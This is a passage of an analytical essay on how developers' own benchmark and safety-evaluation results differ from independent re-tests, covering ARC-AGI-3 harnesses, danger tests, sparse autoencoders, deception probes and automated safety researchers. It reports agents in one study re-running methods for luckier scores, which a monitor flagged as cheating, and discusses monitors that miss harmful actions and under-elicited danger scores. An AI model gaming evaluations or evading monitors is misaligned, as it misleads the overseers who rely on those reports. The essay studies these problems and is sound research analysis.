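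OpenAI's announcement also includes tests that Astra lost, including five on which it trails at least one Claude model. Two of these five are Humanity's Last Exam with tools (57.2 percent against 65.0 for Fable 5.1) and Artificial Analysis's overall index (61.2 against 65.7). AI companies probably can't leave out a bad result on a famous test as easily as the inventors of SMOTE variants can, since somebody else will publish it within days.

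### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

A single harness can matter far more than any of these differences. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small puzzle games with no instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by acting, and the score compares the number of actions with the number that people needed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by the foundation that runs the test, reports Astra's results on its unpublished games in two harnesses:

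| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Standard harness is the same for every company's model and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter uses the memory features built by the model's developer. It preserves the model's private reasoning from one action to the next and summarizes a long conversation when it outgrows the available space. Astra's best run with the Provider Adapter also cost less, at about $18,800 compared with $26,100 in the Standard harness.

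OpenAI had explained the effect in July, before Astra's release, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol had failed in the official harness, which threw away the model's reasoning after each action, so Sol had to work out the game again from a list of past moves and short notes. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest moves. When OpenAI switched on two memory features, Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model produced a sixth as much output.

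ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* had earlier examined the reasoning of two weaker models to find how they failed. OpenAI's experiment suggests that the harness causes some failures of this kind. These are hard to distinguish from failures of the model itself, because a model that has lost its earlier reasoning looks from the outside like one that could not reason.

The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* makes the case that Astra's 99.9 percent is inflated. OpenAI's announcement compared it with 7.8 percent for Sol and 30.2 percent for Claude Opus 5, both from the Standard harness. Astra leads Sol by 92.1 points in that table, but by 54.9 when both models use the Standard harness. Crediting the model with the other 37.2 points is the same kind of error as testing a new metric learning loss with a stronger network and crediting the loss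 with the whole gain. The announcement mentions in a footnote that Astra ran in OpenAI's own harness, but not that the other models ran in a different one.

The case for the higher score is that it measures the model as customers use it. OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning, and both features are on in ChatGPT and Codex. Any outside programmer can use them, and neither was built for ARC-AGI-3. On this view, the Standard harness handicaps Astra, much as small batches handicapped the FastAP loss in the metric learning re-test. ARC Prize does not treat either result as wrong. It uses the Standard harness because it wants to compare models under identical conditions and believes a future general intelligence should manage without special support. It uses the Provider Adapter to measure how well a model does with the support its developer provides.

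Both arguments are sound, but they support different claims. Astra's 99.9 percent, which ARC Prize produced independently, is a fair measure of what Astra can do with its normal memory. Comparing it with Sol's 7.8 percent is unfair, because a fair comparison in the richer harness needs a score for Sol there too. If the two features tripled Sol's score on the unpublished games, as they did on the public ones, Sol would reach about 22 percent and Astra would lead by about 77 points. This rough guess suggests that the Standard harness understates Astra's progress over Sol and that the published table overstates it.

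A model "as sold" can also mean more than one product from the same company. Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding* page lists results for MBABench 2.0, a test of building financial models in spreadsheets, where Astra completed 15.8 percent of the tasks in Codex and 7.9 percent in ChatGPT. With 101 tasks, that is 16 against 8, so luck could account for some of the difference. But a customer who read only the Codex figure could be disappointed by the same model in ChatGPT.

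Opus 5's score of 30.2 percent probably underestimates what the model can do. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) says that a short testing window allowed tests at only one level of reasoning effort. In *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, The Decoder expected a higher score if Opus 5 ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness. NVIDIA then built AVO, a harness that gives the model a lasting memory and a supervisor that redirects it when it gets stuck. AVO scored 100 on the public games using Opus 5.

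NVIDIA invented the method it tested, a harness called AVO. The headline of its article describes a rise from a 30 percent baseline to 100, but the two scores come from different sets of games and different reasoning settings, and NVIDIA warns readers not to treat the difference as AVO's contribution. Another harness, VISTA, was a stronger baseline because it had also completed all 183 levels of the public games with Opus 5. VISTA used 7,542 actions and AVO used 6,624, an improvement of about 12 percent.

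### Different versions of a model and revised scores

An inventor's code can be re-run years later, but outsiders may not be able to test the same model that a company describes in its report. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that o3, a reasoning model, had solved more than 25 percent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI, which built FrontierMath, tested the released model in April 2025 and got about 10 percent. The 15-point drop doesn't cleanly measure inventor advantage, because OpenAI's score came from a version with much more computing time and Epoch used a later, larger set of problems. Still, a buyer who took 25 percent as a description of the product would have been badly misled. Epoch was also not fully independent of OpenAI. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* reports that Epoch was criticized for not disclosing its funding from OpenAI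 until after the o3 announcement.

The same article reports that Meta admitted promoting scores from a different version of a model from the one it gave to developers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) describes a related practice on Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes. The site let some companies test several variants privately and publish only the one they preferred, and Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. If all 27 had been equally good, the highest score would still have been almost two standard deviations above their average, by the same best-of-k arithmetic that applies to tuning.

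It can also be hard for outsiders to tell whether a model was trained on test tasks. According to the changelog in its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic replaced a chart of the model's scores on the public ARC-AGI-1 test tasks with ARC Prize's scores on unpublished ones. Anthropic also corrected its description of the training data to say that it had included the public test tasks as well as the public training tasks, which readers would have struggled to discover on their own.

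OpenAI revised several scores in the hours around Astra's launch, and Forlini traced the changes through archived copies of the announcement. Astra's score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath stayed at 97.6 percent, while Fable 5.1's went from 87.8 to 78 and then to 83. Astra's lead therefore doubled from 9.8 points to 19.6, then fell to about 14.6. OpenAI has since changed Fable 5.1's score in the post back to 87.8. These scores all match whole numbers of correct answers out of 41, which would mean that the lead went from four problems to eight, then to six, and back to four.

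Some revisions went the other way, with two Claude models gaining between 1 and 2 points on a health test. OpenAI told Forlini that scores on most tests vary by a few points depending on the exact model version, the harness and the run, and that it had made corrections to give its best estimates. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy suspected "benchmaxxing", or re-running a test under different conditions to raise the score. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI was not surprised by the changes, because companies are often still settling the model and its configuration in the last days before a launch.

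OpenAI appears to have changed one score by choosing the best result from several settings. The draft it sent to journalists gave Astra 98.6 percent on ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize's result at maximum effort. The published post gave 99.9 percent, ARC Prize's result at high effort. This was the best result from the six effort levels, 1.6 points above their average of 98.3. The difference hardly matters on a test that Astra had nearly completed, but choosing the best result would matter when competing models' scores are close and only one company does it.

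Nobody seems to have systematically compared developers' scores with independent ones, as Buchka and colleagues did for data-cleaning methods. People noticed these cases partly because the scores disagreed, so the cases show how an advantage can arise in company reports but not how often it does.

### When a low score is the convenient one

Companies also test whether a model could help someone break into computers or make biological weapons. A high score on these tests is a disadvantage for the company, because it may oblige the company to add safeguards or restrict access. Companies usually compare the score with a danger threshold, so there is no baseline to underrate. Only the first part of the advantage remains, the developer's score minus the independent one, and it is expected to be negative. A developer who puts little effort into eliciting the model's capabilities will understate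 the danger, and an independent re-test should then find more capability.

Suppose a company has promised stricter security for any model that completes at least half of a set of hacking tasks. Its new model completes 30 percent in a basic harness with one attempt per task, and 60 percent with better tools and several attempts. If these were programming tasks and the company were advertising the model, it would want to publish the higher score, and an independent team using a basic harness would get a result 30 points lower. In the hacking test, however, the company could publish the 30 percent score and stay under its threshold, even though an independent team using better tools and several attempts would get 60 percent.

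Attempts matter especially in this kind of test because an attacker who can recognise a success needs only one. If a model has a probability p of completing a task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of completing it at least once in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 20 percent chance of success (p = 0.2), at least one of ten succeeds 89 percent of the time. Real tasks usually give a smaller increase. On SRE-Bench, which asks models to work out how a program functions without seeing its source code, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9 percent of the tasks in one attempt and 68.7 percent within four. If every task were equally hard, the formula would predict 96 percent for four attempts. Sol evidently has almost no chance on some tasks, even with repeated attempts. Astra went from 88.0 percent to 99.2 percent.

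Sol is also an example of a model whose danger score rose with more elicitation. OpenAI built a version of ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks, from flaws found between June and August 2026. According to Forlini, OpenAI's announcement first listed Sol's score as 5.5 percent and later as 11.5 percent. OpenAI told her that the higher score came from a level of reasoning effort that it doesn't sell, and that it was considering going back to the lower score. The post now shows 5.5 percent. That is the right figure for a customer choosing between products, but 11.5 percent is better for judging how dangerous the model is, since OpenAI's own staff, or a thief who copied the model, could use the higher level of effort.

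Critics have accused developers of stopping too early when trying to get the best performance from their own models. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 needed weaker biology safeguards than its Fable models, partly because Opus 5 wasted time checking its own work and misjudged how much a task required. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, objected that a skilled user would correct both faults with better instructions. He pointed to a 24-hour study costing $10,000, in which the model was allowed to sit idle for eight hours, and suspected that setting the reasoning effort too high was partly to blame. His explanation is plausible, but he did not repeat the study with better instructions, so Opus 5 might have failed anyway.

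More effort does not always raise a score. On ARC-AGI-3, which is not a danger test, Astra scored 35.2 percent in the Standard harness with no extra reasoning and 17.5 percent with a little extra reasoning. Independent testers can also get less out of a model than its developer does. Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* page lists Sol at 85.8 percent, 3 points below OpenAI's figure. If an outside team got less out of a model on a danger test, the model would look safer than it did in its developer's test.

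Developers know which tools and instructions suit their models, and they can test for months before release. ARC Prize, an outside evaluator, had too little time to try a second effort level for Opus 5. Developers can also remove the safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as two configurations of one model, with extra protections in Fable that block certain work in biology and cybersecurity. Someone who could test only Fable 5.1 would learn how well the protections work but relatively little about the underlying model. An outside evaluator could avoid this problem by working inside the company.

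OpenAI's table may understate what Opus 5 can do on SRE-Bench. It lists 12.5 percent for Opus 5 and 88.0 percent for Astra, which OpenAI tested without its production safeguards. Anthropic states that Opus 5's safeguards block the search for vulnerabilities in compiled programs, the kind of program SRE-Bench uses. If those safeguards were active during the test, some of Opus 5's failures could be refusals.

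A danger score can also be too high. On the original ExploitBench, Astra scored 100 percent and Sol 78.5. OpenAI was concerned that the older flaws might have been in the models' training data, so it built the version with recent flaws, on which Astra scored 39.0. The recent flaws may also have been harder to exploit, so the drop does not show how much prior exposure raised Astra's original score.

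Developers don't always prefer a low score on tests of dangerous abilities. OpenAI announced that Astra had reached "Critical", a danger threshold in its safety rules for cybersecurity, and that experts running it without production safeguards had got it to take over hardened web browsers through previously unknown flaws. In the same announcement, OpenAI advertised Astra as the state of the art in cybersecurity and promised wider access for people who defend computer systems. A company that sells this ability has a commercial reason to report it in full but also a reason to play it down, and an outsider can't tell from the score alone which reason had more influence.

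## When AI developers test their own safety techniques

A safety technique is a method for making an AI model behave better or for detecting when it behaves badly. Many come from the companies that build the models, so a developer often both invents and tests a technique. The technique has to do well against simpler ones for the same job, such as telling the model in plain words what to do, which an inventor can underrate in the same ways as any other baseline. It also has to do well in a stress test, which measures the model with and without the technique in situations chosen to make the technique fail.

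Ordinary benchmarks have no counterpart to a stress test. The photographs in a test set stay the same when someone invents a better classifier, but a person who wants to get past a safeguard can study it and keep trying. What matters is therefore the worst result that testers can find, and it gets worse the longer they look. If scores across different kinds of test follow a normal distribution, the expected worst of k tests mirrors the expected best of k tries:

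expected worst of k = μ − c_k × σ

If a technique's scores across different kinds of test have a mean of 90 and a standard deviation of 5, and testers report the lowest score they find, an inventor who tries two kinds of test would report about 87, and outsiders who try 100 would report about 77. If the unprotected model scores 20 in every test, the technique's measured gain falls from 67 points to 57. The inventor may also have designed the technique around the failures that came to mind, and then tested it on those same failures. Outside testing has found several defences against misuse to be far weaker than their inventors first reported.

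### What sparse autoencoders do

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are the best-documented case of a safety technique being outperformed by simpler ones. They are meant to show which concepts a language model is using. At each layer, the model represents each word or piece of a word as a list of numbers, called activations. In Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, each list has 2,304 numbers. A single number is hard to interpret because it usually responds to several unrelated ideas. Many researchers think that the model stores each concept as a particular combination of the numbers, called a direction, and that it has more of these directions than numbers.

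An SAE is a small network that tries to recover those directions. It turns the activations x into a much longer list z, whose entries are called features, and then rebuilds x from them:

z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

rebuilt x = W_dec z + b_dec

Training adjusts the weights W and b to make the rebuilt activations close to the originals while keeping nearly all the features at zero. An SAE for Gemma-2-2B might have 73,728 features, with only about 160 active at once. Each feature has its own direction, given by its part of W_dec. To label a feature, researchers usually show another language model the texts that activate it and ask what those texts have in common.

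In 2023 researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere found features in small models that responded to recognisable things such as DNA sequences and legal terms. Developers then trained SAEs on much larger models, including Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4. SAEs also seemed to let researchers control a model by turning up one feature while the model generates text, which is called steering. For safety, researchers hoped to find features for behaviours like deception and use them to detect or change those behaviours. But nobody has a list of the concepts a language model uses, so for years researchers judged SAEs mostly by indirect scores, such as how accurately they rebuilt the activations.

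### Steering against simple baselines

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared SAEs with simpler techniques at detecting concepts and at steering. They took 500 concepts for each of four layers in two Gemma models. For detection, each method had to tell texts containing a concept from texts without it. For steering, the model answered ordinary requests while a method pushed it towards the concept. A language model then gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for following the request and for fluency, and the team combined the three scores by their harmonic mean:

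overall score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/request + 1/fluency)

Scores of 2, 2 and 1 on the three parts give 1.5, but a zero on any part makes the whole score zero, so a fluent answer that ignores the concept gets zero overall. For each method and concept, the team tuned the steering strength on half of the requests and scored it on the other half.

The table gives some of the averages. Detection scores are AUCs, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect:

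| Method | Detection | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting (asking a model in words) | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE, feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |
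| Linear artificial tomography | 0.712 | 0.127 |

Prompting was more than five times as effective as SAEs at steering, even though the concepts came from the labels of the SAEs' own features. In detection, SAEs did worse mostly because their labels were poor. When Wu and colleagues ignored the labels and used training examples to pick the best feature for each concept, the AUC rose from 0.695 to 0.917, closing about 90 percent of the gap to the best method. However, a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914, so the SAE added almost nothing beyond word counts. Using training examples to pick features did not improve steering.

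The team had a stake in the comparison because it had invented ReFT-r1, which learns to detect and steer at the same time. But that stake can't easily explain why prompting ranked first. The test did put SAEs at some disadvantage, because the ones available for Gemma-2-2B had been trained on a version of the model not yet tuned to follow instructions.

### A reply from the defenders of SAEs

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) partly rebut AxBench in *Steering LLMs?*, arguing that it underrated SAEs. They labelled features using posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where people tag their questions by topic. A feature active mainly in posts tagged "baseball" got that label. For each forum, they kept the 50 best matches that remained after filtering, then tuned the steering strength for each feature. On several forums, the SAEs steered Gemma-2-9B about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. Prompting still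 did better.

Jørgensen and Hansen also tested 100 random features with the labels published for those features and got scores close to AxBench's, so the improvement came mainly from using different features and labels. They kept one layer and four forums out of the tuning, which makes it less likely that the method works only on the data they used to develop it.

Jørgensen and Hansen's comparison with LoRA is weaker than it looks, because they took LoRA's score from AxBench instead of running it on their own labels. Prompting did clearly better on the new labels than on the old ones, possibly because the new labels were simpler, and LoRA might have improved too. They also gave the SAE an easier test. AxBench started from a random sample of concepts, while they kept the concepts that the SAE represented best. Someone who needs to steer a model away from deception has to use the SAE's feature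 for deception, even if it is a poor one.

One explanation Jørgensen and Hansen give for the difference is that AxBench used a single steering strength for every feature. This is doubtful, because AxBench describes choosing the strength separately for every concept. Their stronger point is that steering with features, which they describe as controlled damage to the model, makes a poor product but a useful experiment, because it can show whether a feature affects what the model writes.

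### Probes built from SAE features

A probe is a small classifier that uses a model's activations to predict whether a text has some property. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested whether probes work better on sparse autoencoder (SAE) features than on the raw activations. They expected the features to help most when examples were scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled, because a probe using a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn the wrong pattern than one using thousands of raw numbers.

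They collected 113 data sets, on subjects from grammar to newspaper headlines, and used five kinds of classifier, with ten settings each, as baselines. For each data set, they picked the method with the best validation score and recorded its test score, first without SAE probes among the choices and then with them. The difference measures what SAEs would add for someone who already had the ordinary tools. With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe had the best validation score on 14 data sets, but including SAE probes lowered the average test score slightly. SAE probes also gave no average advantage when data was scarce or unbalanced. Validation scores were unreliable with mislabelled data, so the team compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression and again found no benefit.

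Anthropic researchers reported a slight advantage for SAE probes in 2024, but Kantamneni and colleagues suggest that a weak baseline may explain it. The Anthropic researchers took each SAE feature's highest value anywhere in the text, which helps when the evidence is spread over many words, and did the same with the raw activations. But a high value in one dimension of the raw activations usually means little, so using the same procedure for both favoured the SAE probes, much as a shared learning rate can favour one fine-tuning method over another.

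Kantamneni and colleagues repeated this in steps. When the SAE probes and the baselines both read only the last word, the SAE probes won on 2.2 percent of data sets. When only the SAE probes could read the whole text, they won on 19.6 percent. That fell to 8.7 percent when the baselines could read the whole text too, through a method that learned which words to attend to. Kantamneni and colleagues describe using 60 data sets, but the three percentages fit 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46, so they are only rough estimates. The 2024 study also used a single data set, which could have been one of the few where SAEs help.

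One feature seemed to detect the phrase "living room" and had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences. When the team translated the sentences into French, the AUC fell to 0.64 because the feature did not respond to the French phrase at all. A developer who relied on a "deception" feature could similarly miss deception in situations unlike the ones used to label the feature.

One SAE feature did pick out ungrammatical sentences that a well-known test had marked as correct, and it did much better than logistic regression on those sentences. But the team later found that logistic regression could also reveal that the test had many wrong labels. The team also compared eight SAE designs from about 14 months of research. Newer designs had improved on indirect measures, but their probing scores showed only a slight upward trend, which was not statistically significant.

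### A team that published against its own method

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had released a large public collection of SAEs, Gemma Scope, and had reason to want them to succeed. In a 2025 report, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues described using them to detect users who intend harm, a practical safety task. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, with harmful intent disguised in ways that had not appeared in training. The team predicted that sparse probes, which use only a few SAE features, would work better on the new prompts.

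The result was the opposite. An ordinary linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of all the activations, had an AUC of 0.999 on the new prompts. Single SAE features did much worse. Probes with about 20 features handled familiar prompts well but did noticeably worse on the new ones. The team suspected that its SAEs had been trained on too little conversation, so it trained them further on chats, but this closed only about half of the gap. Even a probe on the SAE's full reconstruction of the activations did worse than one on the originals, so the SAE was losing some of the relevant information.

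The comparison was somewhat unfair to SAEs because they had helped to improve the data used for both methods. An early SAE probe relied on a feature for question marks, and from this the team learned that the harmless prompts included questions and the harmful ones did not. Removing such clues made the linear probe more reliable too. Smith and colleagues kept using SAEs for this kind of exploration but made developing them further a lower priority. They also cited other teams' negative results on steering and on unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge from a model.

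Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both this report and the study of 113 data sets, so the findings are not independent. But both men had helped develop SAEs, and an interest in the method's success would have biased them towards finding that it worked.

### Comparing trained SAEs with partly random ones

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested the indirect scores themselves. They first made artificial activations from 3,200 known features, so they could check which ones an SAE found. When the features varied in frequency, as they seem to in real models, three of four leading SAE designs recovered only 7 to 9 percent of them, mainly the most common ones, while the fourth recovered 43 percent. All four explained about 71 percent of the variation in the activations, so the usual measure of accuracy could not distinguish the better design.

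For real language models, the team built baselines by fixing part of the SAE at random values and training the rest. These baselines scored close to fully trained SAEs on the standard measures: 0.87 against 0.90 for how easily another model could interpret the features, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for targeted edits.

These baselines were not entirely random. In one version, training could move each direction as long as its cosine similarity to its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or more. The moved direction could then have a similarity of up to 0.6 with a direction at right angles to the start, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, so the baseline could learn part of a real feature. The experiment shows that a high score on these measures is poor evidence that a trained SAE has learned something useful, although it may have. An inventor who compared a new SAE only with older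 SAEs would not have discovered this weakness in the measures.

### Looking for truthfulness in activations

Researchers have tried to use activations to tell whether a model believes what it says. One technique, linear artificial tomography (LAT), appeared in 2023 as a way of finding directions for properties such as honesty. In AxBench's version, it divides the training texts' activations into random pairs, and for each pair h_i and h_j calculates the difference, scaled to length 1:

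δ = (h_i − h_j) / |h_i − h_j|

It then takes the direction in which these differences vary most. Difference in means, which other researchers had used to separate true statements from false ones, is even simpler:

direction = average activation with the concept − average activation without it

AxBench reported an average AUC of 0.942 for difference in means and 0.712 for LAT. Across the four layers, difference in means ranged from 0.921 to 0.955, while LAT ranged from 0.809 down to 0.572, which is little better than guessing.

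The formulas suggest why. Half of the training texts contained the concept, so only about half of LAT's random pairs compared activations with and without it. The other pairs differed only in unrelated ways, such as topic or style, and the strongest direction across all the pairs may reflect one of those. Difference in means uses the labels to compare average activations with and without the concept, so most unrelated variation cancels out. LAT doesn't use labels, which would be an advantage when none are available, but AxBench supplied 144 labelled examples for each concept.

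AxBench tested a wide range of concepts rather than truthfulness in particular, so it did not repeat the inventors' experiments on honesty and does not measure inventor advantage in them. It does show that subtracting two averages can work much better than a more elaborate technique for the same purpose. An inventor's report that LAT detects dishonesty better than chance is therefore not enough to show that anyone should use it.

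### Simple probes held up

Linear probes and difference in means are safety techniques too, and they did well when tested by people who had not invented them. Wu and colleagues found that both detected concepts slightly better than their own method, ReFT-r1, though the differences were not statistically significant. The DeepMind team had expected the linear probe to generalise less well than SAE features, and was surprised by how well it did. It concluded that developers could already use linear probes to monitor models for unsafe behaviour with little compute. It also cited work by Apollo Research, a safety organisation, in which linear probes detected deception better than SAE probes.

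These results support probes for detection only. Difference in means scored 0.239 in steering, far below prompting, and the linear probe scored 0.098. The probes also had no single published gain to re-test, so their inventor advantage is unknown. The disguises in DeepMind's test were meant to fool the language model, and a stress test would also include people trying to evade the probe itself.

A probe with a nearly perfect AUC can still produce many false alarms. Suppose it catches 99 percent of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless ones. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, the probe flags 990 harmful requests and 9,990 harmless ones in every million. Only about one alarm in 11 is correct, so the developer needs another way to check the flagged requests.

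### Automated and human safety researchers

AI agents can now invent and test safety techniques themselves. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, reported an experiment from Anthropic's fellowship programme. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small open models, including deception, flattery and giving in to harmful requests. For each behaviour, they tried to raise the model's scores on three to five public benchmarks. The study measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

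gap closed = (new score − starting score) / (1 − starting score)

A model whose score rises from 0.6 to 0.9 has closed 75 percent of the gap to 1.0. The study combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method scored zero overall if there was even one benchmark it didn't improve. The study also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

For seven of the ten behaviours, the study also tested ideas from people who had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had published on one of the ten problems. The two sides worked under very different conditions:

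| | Human researchers | Automated researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 28 people with 30 ideas | 5 agents per behaviour |
| Time | up to 8 hours per idea | up to 48 hours per agent |
| Methods scored per behaviour | about 4 | about 150 |
| Saw results and revised the method | no | yes |
| Cost per hour | $150 | about $4 |

The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven behaviours. On deception, according to Anthropic's public summary, the AI agents closed 85 percent of the gap and the humans closed 20 percent. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results. They add that the agents' figure is biased upwards, since it is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. By the best-of-k arithmetic, if two sides were equally good, one with 100 tries would lead one with 5 by 1.35 standard deviations on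 average. The agents could also learn from each result, which is a bigger advantage than luck.

The rules particularly disadvantaged first drafts. On three of the seven behaviours, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general abilities. A researcher who saw that result might have fixed the idea with gentler training. The agents had many more tries, but their working time did not cost more. Five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960 in model use, plus the cost of running the experiments, while one person working for 8 hours cost $1,200.

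In a fairer experiment from the same study, 30 new agent runs started from a human idea and 30 others chose their own direction. Both groups could revise their methods, and they performed about equally well. This suggests that the agents' lead came mostly from repeated testing, and gives little reason to think their initial ideas were better.

The study's stress tests were more careful than its comparison with humans. Chen and colleagues hid one benchmark for each behaviour from the agents, and the agents' top method beat the untrained model on all ten. The researchers then used Petri, a program in which one AI model invents situations to provoke bad behaviour in another. The selected methods improved on the untrained model in almost every case. This was a proper test because the researchers had not used Petri to select the methods. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 both invented the situations and judged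 the responses, and an outside team might think of different situations.

An extra experiment showed why such tests are needed. When agents had to propose more novel methods against flattery, the winning method beat the ordinary agents' methods on the benchmarks, but under Petri it was barely safer than the untrained model.

The check on general abilities could miss a 10-point loss, which a developer would need to know about when deciding whether to use one of these methods. Scores for following detailed instructions fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The methods still passed because the samples were small and the check could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check rules out a collapse but doesn't show that abilities are unchanged.

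The agents also sometimes re-ran the same method in the hope of a luckier score, a familiar source of false gains. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods for cheating, and 26 of those were such re-runs. One re-run reached the top three on its leaderboard, although the study did not report it as a winning method.

### What a false gain costs in deployment

If a recommender system's claimed gain is false, its users get slightly worse recommendations and other researchers waste some time. But a developer may rely on a safety technique when deciding to release a model, let it act with less supervision or remove another safeguard. Suppose a company believes that its monitor catches 95 of every 100 harmful actions, but it actually catches 60. The monitor will miss 40 instead of 5, eight times as many as the company planned for. The company may not find out for a long time, because the monitor doesn't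 record the actions it misses.

Tests that are too easy can have the same effect. After cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release checks "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has since added tests for these behaviours, including a misconfigured hacking exercise that cannot be solved using only the permitted targets. A developer that measures a safety technique with the same kind of checks could also miss the technique's failures, although this case does not show that Anthropic overstated the gain from any particular technique.

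An unfair re-test can also do harm by persuading developers to abandon a useful technique. Jørgensen and Hansen's results suggest that the weakness of SAEs may lie partly in how researchers train and label them, and DeepMind's team did not rule out using them again. But researchers can return to a neglected technique later, whereas a developer may be unable to undo the harm from a model it released because of a false gain.

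## Which checks remove the advantage, and what they cost

Researchers have designed several checks against the inventor advantage, and AI developers could use most of them. None removes the advantage entirely. Some mainly correct for an underrated baseline, and others for an overrated new method.

| Check | What it removes | What it leaves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal tuning budgets | The part of a lead that comes from searching longer | Badly chosen search ranges | A full search for every baseline |
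| Score reported against budget | The freedom to pick a budget that suits the new method | Badly chosen search ranges | Very little, if the team keeps its records |
| One shared codebase | Differences in software, data preparation and scoring | Errors in the shared code | Months of engineering |
| Each method's own authors tune it | Baselines run by people who don't know them | Old methods that nobody enters | Many teams' cooperation |
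| Neutral comparison | The wish for one method to win | Lack of skill with some methods | A large study with no new method to publish |
| Protocol fixed in advance | Choices made after seeing the results | A poor test chosen in good faith | Less freedom to fix the test later |
| Competition with hidden tests | Fitting the method to the test answers | Tasks too narrow to be useful | Fresh data, organisers and computing |

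### Equal budgets and published curves

Equal tuning budgets prevent an inventor from gaining a lead just by trying more settings for the new method. Re-testers have often seen leads shrink after this correction. *Are We Learning Yet?* (Liao, Taori and colleagues, 2021), a review of 107 papers on how machine learning researchers test their methods, noted that the metric learning results closely resembled those of re-tests in several other areas, including networks for graph data and training with few labelled examples.

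Dodge and colleagues recommended plotting the expected best score against the number of trials, which also shows whether the best method changes with the budget. But both checks measure the budget in trials, and a trial can improve one method much more than another.

### Why an equal number of trials can be unfair

Suppose that good values fill a fifth of the range searched for each hyperparameter. For a method with one hyperparameter, a random trial finds a good value 20 percent of the time. A method with three needs all of them to be good at once, which happens in 0.2³ = 0.8 percent of trials. The chance that at least one of 20 trials succeeds is then:

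one hyperparameter: 1 − 0.8^20 = 99 percent

three hyperparameters: 1 − 0.992^20 = 15 percent

Real methods usually differ less than this, because some hyperparameters hardly affect the score. Whether the comparison is unfair depends on its purpose. Someone who can run only 20 trials should probably choose the simpler method, which is why Lucic and colleagues defended equal budgets for GANs. A researcher who wants to know which method is better when well tuned could get the wrong answer from an equal budget.

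Old methods also come with settings that earlier users found. If good settings fill 2 percent of the range a newcomer would search but 20 percent of the range experienced users recommend, a 90 percent chance of finding one takes the newcomer 114 trials and the experienced user 11. The old method therefore starts with an uncounted advantage of about 100 trials. The inventor of a new method gains a similar advantage from months of development. Inherited settings can also be harmful, as when inventors of optimizers kept GPT-3's learning rate for AdamW on much smaller models.

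### How the search range can decide the winner

Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021) formalized this problem in *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It*. As an example, they compared image classifiers trained with Adam, the optimizer from which AdamW derives, and with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), an older and simpler optimizer. They first repeated a well-known experiment that tuned the learning rate but left Adam's other settings at their defaults, and SGD had the higher test accuracy. When they also tuned Adam's ε setting, the two performed about equally well.

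Confidence intervals did not reveal the problem because they measured only the variation between runs at the chosen settings, and a different search could have found other settings.

Adam's update rule suggests why ε mattered so much. Leaving out some small corrections, each step is:

step = learning rate × m / (√v + ε)

Here m is a running average of a parameter's gradients and v is a running average of their squares. Adam normally uses v to give each parameter its own step size. If ε is much larger than √v, the denominator is almost the same for every parameter, and Adam behaves like SGD with momentum (SGD that averages recent gradients). In a later experiment, Cooper and colleagues settled on values of ε between 10^10 and 10^12, large enough for this to happen. So Adam probably matched SGD with momentum by behaving like it, and the result is little evidence of whether Adam's separate step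 sizes help.

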